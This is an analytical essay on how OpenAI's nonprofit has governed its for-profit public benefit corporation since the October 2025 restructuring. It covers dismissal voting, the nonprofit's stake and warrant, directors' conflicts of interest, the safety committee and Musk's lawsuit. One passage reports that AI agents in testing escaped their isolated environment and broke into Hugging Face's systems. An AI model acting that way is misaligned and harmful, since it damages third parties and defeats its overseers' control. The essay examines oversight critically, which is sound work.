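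If the bylaws are as Schizer described them, the nonprofit's directors would first ask the PBC's board to dismiss the chief executive. If too few PBC directors agreed, the nonprofit could use its Class N stock to remove those who refused and appoint others. The new PBC board would then vote on the dismissal. The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to notify the attorney general before replacing directors this way.

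Whether the nonprofit would need to replace anyone depends on how much the two boards overlap. At completion the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, which therefore had six non-employee directors, and the two-thirds rule required four of them to support a dismissal. If five of the nonprofit's directors had wanted Altman gone, at least four of them would also have been on the PBC's board, enough to dismiss him without replacing anyone.

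It starts to matter when a second nonprofit director leaves the PBC's board, as the memorandum requires within a year. If nobody replaces that director, five non-employee directors remain, and four of them must still agree. A five-vote majority on the nonprofit's board might then include only three of those five, in which case the nonprofit would have to replace at least one of the PBC's directors before it could win the vote. Drecksler reports that Altman would need only two allies on the board to survive the vote, which is correct with five non-employee directors, but with six he would need three.

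So a determined majority of the nonprofit's board can still remove the chief executive, though it may take several votes instead of one. The delay would give him time to rally support, which could make removing him harder. In 2023, however, the directors had the votes they needed and lost because the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the October 2025 terms do nothing to prevent that from happening again.

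### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit gave up its right to all returns above the caps and received 26 percent of the PBC. The stake was worth about $130 billion at completion, when OpenAI was valued at roughly $500 billion. That was far more than the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025, partly because OpenAI's valuation had risen. But 26 percent was close to the quarter share that many of Piper's experts had considered much too low.

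In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) argued that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is the best financial argument for the exchange. The old right might not have paid anything for decades, if ever. The nonprofit can sell or borrow against ordinary shares much sooner, if it can find buyers and the terms allow it. Taylor announced that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience" (technical work to reduce the risks of AI), but he gave no timetable.

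The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit will get them if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and will get more the further the price exceeds that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6 percent a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, it would raise OpenAI's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant could yield.

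Not for Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed, since the nonprofit gains if the share price rises sharply. The risk is real, but the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, and rushing out a model that caused a disaster before then would be unlikely to increase it.

A later tax filing gives a rough idea of what the warrant may be worth. The nonprofit reported assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $14 million at the start of the year, which made it the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the breakdown from The New York Times, which obtained the filing. The nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. Those rights are separate from the 26 percent stake and are probably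 the warrant. The quoted passage does not identify them, but IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same story, describes the holdings as equity and warrants.

Almost all of this wealth depends on the price of one company's shares. By June 2026 investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Garfinkle, 2026). A 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion at that valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage has probably fallen below that as OpenAI sold new shares.

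Whether the public gained or lost from the exchange depends on the size of the old caps, and OpenAI has not disclosed them. An example with assumed figures shows why they matter. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually paid out $3 trillion. Under the old rule, the nonprofit would have received the $2 trillion above the caps. A constant 26 percent stake would bring it $0.78 trillion. (This leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's earlier 2 percent.)

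With a smaller success, the new stake would give the nonprofit more than the old rule. If the caps totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out that amount, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule and $260 billion under the new stake. With those caps, the two arrangements would pay the same at about $1.35 trillion, where the amount above the caps is 26 percent of the total payout. Whatever the size of the caps, the old rule pays more once payouts exceed them by about 35 percent.

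The few public clues about the real caps are inconclusive. Musk's lawyers put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at $500 billion, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. That would be 500 times the investment, which is hard to reconcile with the multiple of 100 that OpenAI announced for its first round. The $92 billion return reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), from planning documents shown in court, was Microsoft's target for its early investments rather than a cap.

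The caps may also have been set to rise. At the yearly rate *The Economist* had reported, caps of $1 trillion would pass $3 trillion within seven years. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion after that, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old caps, so the new stake would be a much better deal for it.

So nobody outside the negotiations can say whether $130 billion and a warrant was a fair price. The attorneys general had more information. Jennings had Moelis's advice, and Bonta's agreement not to object relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The exchange does, though, leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes a very large but ordinary company, and worse off if AGI brings the extraordinary profits that the caps were created to share, unless the warrant makes up the difference.

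## How nonprofit control has worked since October 2025

In November 2025, Not for Private Gain suggested that how OpenAI used its new structure might matter more than the legal terms, and it listed five signs to watch over the next year. It wanted directors who sat on both boards to keep their two sets of duties apart, and OpenAI to tell the public more. It also wanted the nonprofit to appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise, hire an independent chief executive and give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff. By December 2026, the only one of these steps the nonprofit had clearly taken was appointing the director.

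### Directors with two jobs

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026.

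The overlap matters because the nonprofit controls the company mainly through its power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and the nine people who sit on both boards would have to decide whether to dismiss themselves. Not for Private Gain argued that this power becomes "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards are loyal mostly to the PBC.

In safety and security decisions, directors who sit on both boards must consider only the mission, so holding back a dangerous model breaks no duty to shareholders. On other matters their duties can conflict, because they must weigh investors' interests as PBC directors but serve only the mission as nonprofit directors. To address this, the California Attorney General required yearly training on fiduciary duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers. OpenAI has not said how directors have handled any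 actual conflict, or whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

Training does nothing about directors' financial interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned assessment from October 2026, lists several:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras.
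- Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion energy company, is worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from Helion.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he can profit when it buys from them. Not for Private Gain (2026) adds that Vélez's and Vince's companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

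The report card describes "a pattern of self-dealing". Its list shows that several people had a motive to favour certain suppliers, but not that they influenced the contracts. Directors can deal with such conflicts by staying out of the decision, but outsiders cannot check whether they did because OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

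EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits by LAist's count, probably wrote the report card. Its writers refer to a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as their own, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter from the coalition urging Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The nonprofit announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. He joined both the board and the Safety and Security Committee. While at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who make them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

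The same day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He presented these numbers as rough personal beliefs rather than the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He did not mean his decision to join as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he wanted outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

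The report card treats the timing as a public relations move, because the appointment came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety and about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for a second director who served only the nonprofit. That may be right, but Christiano has the expertise that Not for Private Gain had asked for, and he has publicly said that OpenAI is not doing enough, which makes him a poor choice for a board that wants a committee that would stay quiet.

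The appointment may not meet the exact wording of the memorandum, which required "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, someone already a director in October 2025 had to give up a seat on the PBC's board, but the nonprofit recruited a newcomer instead. The report card treats the requirement as met, and the OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the attorneys general.

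The choice affects how easily the nonprofit could dismiss Altman. Since nobody left the PBC's board, it appears to have nine members, eight of them non-employees. Under the two-thirds rule that Musk's expert witness described, six of those eight would have to vote for dismissal. Six directors also make up a majority of the nonprofit's board, but if Kolter and Christiano were among them, only four could vote on the PBC's board. To reach two-thirds, they would first have to remove at least two of the PBC's other directors.

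### No chief executive and no known committee staff

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said its board was looking for an executive director. It had not appointed one by early September, and the post still appears to be vacant. The foundation has filled other senior jobs, several of them with people from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its work on AI resilience, and Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee, directs operations. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, runs the life sciences programme.

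These people give out money or keep the organisation running. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the PBC or supporting the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time directors. An independent chief executive could at least have made oversight someone's daily job.

The nonprofit can fix this because its board has the final say on what staff and resources the PBC must reasonably provide. Contrary to the report card, the memorandum has no clause requiring the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. If the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit's board has not insisted on any.

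Taylor's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit suggests why. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is a strange description from the chair of a board whose committee can halt the PBC's models. But the question was about research, so he may not have meant to leave out the nonprofit's oversight role.

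### What the committee has done

Kolter told the same court in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had also caused delays on many other occasions, he said, by asking for more information before its final review. He said OpenAI had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit uses its power over releases. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were affected, when or why, and the committee is older than the restructuring, so the delays may have come before October 2025. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release altogether. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee or that the committee asked for little.

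The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee had authority over how OpenAI tested the models, even though they were unreleased, because its remit covers development as well as release.

OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. It has not said whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs or took part in the decision to keep testing. If the committee knew, it shares responsibility for that decision, but if nobody told it, the nonprofit had the same problem as the 2023 board, which depended on the chief executive for information.

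In August OpenAI promised new safeguards and said it would slow the training of its models in the meantime. It also said it would update its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not changed the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

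OpenAI released its next major model, Astra, in early September. The committee presumably agreed, since it has the final say on releases. InternetUA reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the safety incidents by the time Christiano joined the board.

Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to the report card. Not for Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions. "Potentially" is justified, because an accident can happen even to people who put safety first. To show a breach, Bonta would need evidence that OpenAI kept testing for commercial reasons. In November 2025 the coalition had asked the attorneys general to require written records of how the committee reached important decisions, which would help in a case like this.

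### The mission statement and public reporting

OpenAI's tax filings once described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a later filing, OpenAI shortened this to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, removing both "safely" and the words about financial return, which Samuel had quoted as OpenAI's founding promise. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the removal of "safely" with the restructuring.

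But the nonprofit's legal purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation, not in a description on a tax form. Not for Private Gain was already quoting that purpose without "safely" in April 2025. The memorandum then kept the certificate's wording for the nonprofit and gave the PBC the same mission. The change in how OpenAI described its mission therefore didn't alter the mission that binds its directors.

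The report card wrongly states that the restructuring removed safety from the nonprofit's mission. It also lists four safety teams as dissolved since the restructuring, but OpenAI closed the first of them, the superalignment team, in May 2024. The word "safely" was still a public commitment, and it is fair to ask why OpenAI deleted it from the form. But the memorandum's rule on safety decisions gives an attorney general much more to enforce than that word did.

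The PBC's first yearly report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Tufts University professor Ebrahim (2026) points out that a PBC's board decides how to weigh interests and what to report about them. So even a report published on time could leave out the committee's delays or its part in the Hugging Face investigation.

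The nonprofit still has not released the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers. OpenAI has also not explained how it would carry out the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first.

OpenAI's nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted by Slashdot. In March 2026 the nonprofit said it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, or about 0.6 percent of the $167 billion in assets it had reported. The law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year. This rule does not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, which is not a private foundation, but Not for Private Gain considers the pace of spending odd for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon.

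### Musk's lawsuit

Much of the public evidence about the nonprofit's oversight came from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a source of wealth for insiders and Microsoft. His two claims at trial were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that the leaders had misused money given for a charitable purpose. He also argued that the nonprofit still existed but that the business had sidelined it, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

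In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk an injunction to block the restructuring while the case continued, holding that he had not shown he was likely to win. But she thought an injunction would be justified if his donations had created a charitable trust, and she offered an early trial because of the public interest in the question.

The judge split the trial into two phases, the first covering only liability, Piedmont Exedra reported. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it, or what the remedy should be if they had. Musk is appealing. Even if he wins on the time limit, a court would still have to decide whether a trust was breached.

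OpenAI no longer faces an immediate risk that a court will undo its restructuring, but the verdict did not find the restructuring lawful. Unless the appeal succeeds, enforcement is mostly up to the attorneys general, who agreed to the structure Musk challenged.

### Is the control nominal?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the restructuring "impermissible" on the day it closed because it placed the nonprofit below the business. EyesOnOpenAI wants the attorneys general to move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit and cites the conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California as a precedent.

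Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI with Google and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of the industry. Their legal structures differ greatly, but she concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", because building AI takes more money than a company can raise without satisfying investors. If she is right, a stricter memorandum would not have helped much.

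The critics' best evidence is that the nonprofit seems to have made little use of its powers. In the first year of this arrangement, it is not known to have removed any of the PBC's directors or built a team to oversee the company. Doing either against the PBC's wishes would be hard, because nine of the eleven people deciding also run the PBC.

OpenAI and the attorneys general can reply that the terms are binding. OpenAI could loosen its old profit caps by agreement with investors, but it cannot end the memorandum without California's consent. A court can also enforce the memorandum, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". The attorneys general also know more than the public, since OpenAI had to give Bonta documents such as the contract that sets out the committee's approval right. Inside Philanthropy reports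 that Taylor has argued the structure keeps "mission-focused governance" at the centre.

Even a board that controls a company well may rarely need to use its strongest powers. If the PBC's managers expect the committee to refuse an unsafe model, they will fix it before asking for approval. Kolter's account of delays without any argument and Christiano's appointment both fit this reading. But a weak committee would look much the same from outside, so the missing annual report matters a lot.

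Altman has also put off OpenAI's stock market listing past 2026, citing safety. This counts against the claim that investors always win, since many want to be able to sell their shares. But the chief executive announced the delay, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit's board required it.

A stock market listing would test the nonprofit's control more directly. The nonprofit may be able to set conditions on the listing, because it must approve most new kinds of voting shares. Not for Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm beforehand that the Class N stock and the committee's contractual rights will survive.
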